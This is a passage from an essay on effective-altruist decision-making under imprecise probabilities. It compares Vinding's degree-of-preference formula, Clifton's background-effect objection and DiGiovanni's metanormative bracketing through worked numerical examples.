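If A runs from −1 to 100 and B from −100 to 1, the midpoints are 49.5 and −49.5 and each half-width is 50.5. The result is 99 ÷ 101, or about 0.98. A result near 1 means a strong preference for A, near −1 a strong preference for B, and near 0 little preference. If one option is better on every probability function, Vinding counts that as a full preference whatever the formula gives.

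The formula favours the AI safety work in DiGiovanni's simpler example, in which success was ten times as likely as failure. The total in that example ran from −0.15 to +3.4, so the midpoint is 1.625 and the half-width is 1.775. Compared with doing nothing, the work scores 1.625 ÷ 1.775, or about 0.92. The maximality rule leaves the two options unranked because of a few unlikely combinations of estimates, which seems a real weakness in the rule.

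But the formula can disagree with bracketing. In the example about nets, the total for nets ran from −60 to 30, with a midpoint of −15 and a half-width of 45, while the wish was worth exactly 6. The degree of preference for nets is (−15 − 6) ÷ 45, or about −0.47, so Vinding's formula favours the wish even though bracketing favours nets on the same numbers. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that these proposals don't all support common sense.

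### What the midpoint depends on

Vinding doesn't want one extreme estimate to be able to block a verdict, but in his formula one can reverse the verdict. Suppose a programme is worth between −2 and +5 compared with doing nothing. The midpoint is 1.5, and the score is 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or 0.43. Adding a single estimate of −20 lowers the midpoint to −7.5 and the score to −0.6, which favours doing nothing. Vinding calls the formula only a simple example and suggests giving better-supported estimates more weight. That would help, but a donor would then need to know how well supported each estimate is.

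Clifton points out that adding the same background effects to both options can reverse the verdict. Vinding works through a case with four estimates to show how.

| Estimate | A | B | Background | A with background | B with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Without the background, A ranges from −1 to 1 and B from −2 to 0, so A is preferred to degree 0.5. With the background, the ranges swap and B is preferred to degree 0.5, even though the background is the same for both options and doesn't change the difference between them on any estimate.

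Vinding replies that such a reversal can happen only where the maximality rule gives no ranking, and that he finds it easier to accept than what that rule implies about torture. The possibility of reversal is still a serious problem for a longtermist, because most of the universe is background to any donation. A donor who used the formula might have to estimate the welfare of distant aliens, whom the donation would never affect, before choosing a charity.

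Clifton would instead take the midpoint of the differences between the options. In the table the differences are 1, −1, −1 and 1, so their midpoint is zero with or without the background. This avoids the reversal but can produce circular rankings, as bracketing does.

His main concern, which DiGiovanni shares, is that nobody can locate the ends of the ranges precisely enough for such methods to work. If the programme's worst case is −2 but its best case could be anywhere from +1 to +5, its score could be anywhere from −0.33 to 0.43. Vinding accepts that the verdict is unclear in such cases, but expects far fewer of them than under the maximality rule. Mogensen asked a different question, about what it means to prefer something to a degree when "is A at least as good as B?" seems to need a yes or a no.

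### Quiet options

Vinding would put most resources into research that improves such estimates and into building up money and people that altruists can use later, with smaller bets on reducing suffering now and on making AI systems cooperative. He argues that past discoveries have more often overturned the case for large, specific projects than the case for learning and saving, and that people with flexible resources can respond to the next discovery. DiGiovanni again points to off-target effects, such as those on lock-in, which could outweigh the benefit of being able to respond. Vinding agrees that these effects may be large, but thinks they only weaken the case. His argument is more convincing for private saving than for recruiting people, since efforts to interest people in AI risk helped to start the companies now racing to build powerful AI. DiGiovanni also warns that our future selves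 may not share our aims. Vinding replies that psychologists have found people's core values to be fairly stable in adulthood, which somewhat reassures an individual saver but is less reassuring for a fund meant to last for centuries.

### Falling back on other moral reasons

DiGiovanni's argument doesn't affect other moral reasons, such as honesty and compassion, but it isn't obvious how to combine them with an impartial view that doesn't rank the options.

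Suppose you are deciding whether to kick a puppy. You give 90% of the weight to an impartial view that considers all consequences, and 10% to following your conscience. Kicking the puppy might, by some unlikely chain of events, make human extinction slightly more or less likely. The impartial view therefore values kicking the puppy at anything from −1,000 to +1,000 compared with leaving it alone. Your conscience values it at −100. The weighted total runs from

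0.9 × −1,000 + 0.1 × −100 = −910

to

0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × −100 = +890,

so you can't say that kicking the puppy is wrong. The impartial view has no verdict of its own, but it prevents you from reaching one.

DiGiovanni's solution, metanormative bracketing, applies top-down bracketing to moral views instead of beneficiaries. You look for the largest groups of views that together give a clear answer, and act on that answer if the groups agree. In the puppy case, you set aside the impartial view and follow your conscience, so you leave the puppy alone. You can still weight the remaining views by how much is at stake on each.

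*Impartial Partially* finds a tension in this proposal. DiGiovanni says that a view favoring neither of two actions gives no reason to object to either, which suggests judging each view separately and setting aside those that favor neither action. But under the top-down version, such a view can still affect the choice when combining it with other views gives a clear answer.

The result can also depend on how someone divides their moral views. In one example, an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw in a product and can either tell the press or report it inside the company. If she treats her concerns for good consequences and for virtue as two views, both actions are permissible. If she divides each of them into two narrower views, for instance by separating honesty from loyalty, only one action is permissible. DiGiovanni leaves this problem for later work, though he thinks any division would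 rule out clearly immoral acts.

DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours near-term causes for donors, because he gives some weight to bracketing over consequences, which supports those causes. A longtermist could answer that far more is at stake on views based on precise credences, so those views should dominate even if they get little weight. DiGiovanni replies that those stakes depend on estimates he considers poorly justified, and that the reasons behind bracketing are stronger. This reply will persuade only people who already agree with him about best guesses.

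He doesn't think longtermist reasons should always lose. If a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed strategic advice, he thinks metanormative bracketing would require giving the advice that one's longtermist views support. Thinking about it would sacrifice little by near-term standards, and a great deal is at stake according to those views. Choosing a career is different, because years spent on a longtermist cause could have been spent on people one clearly knows how to help.
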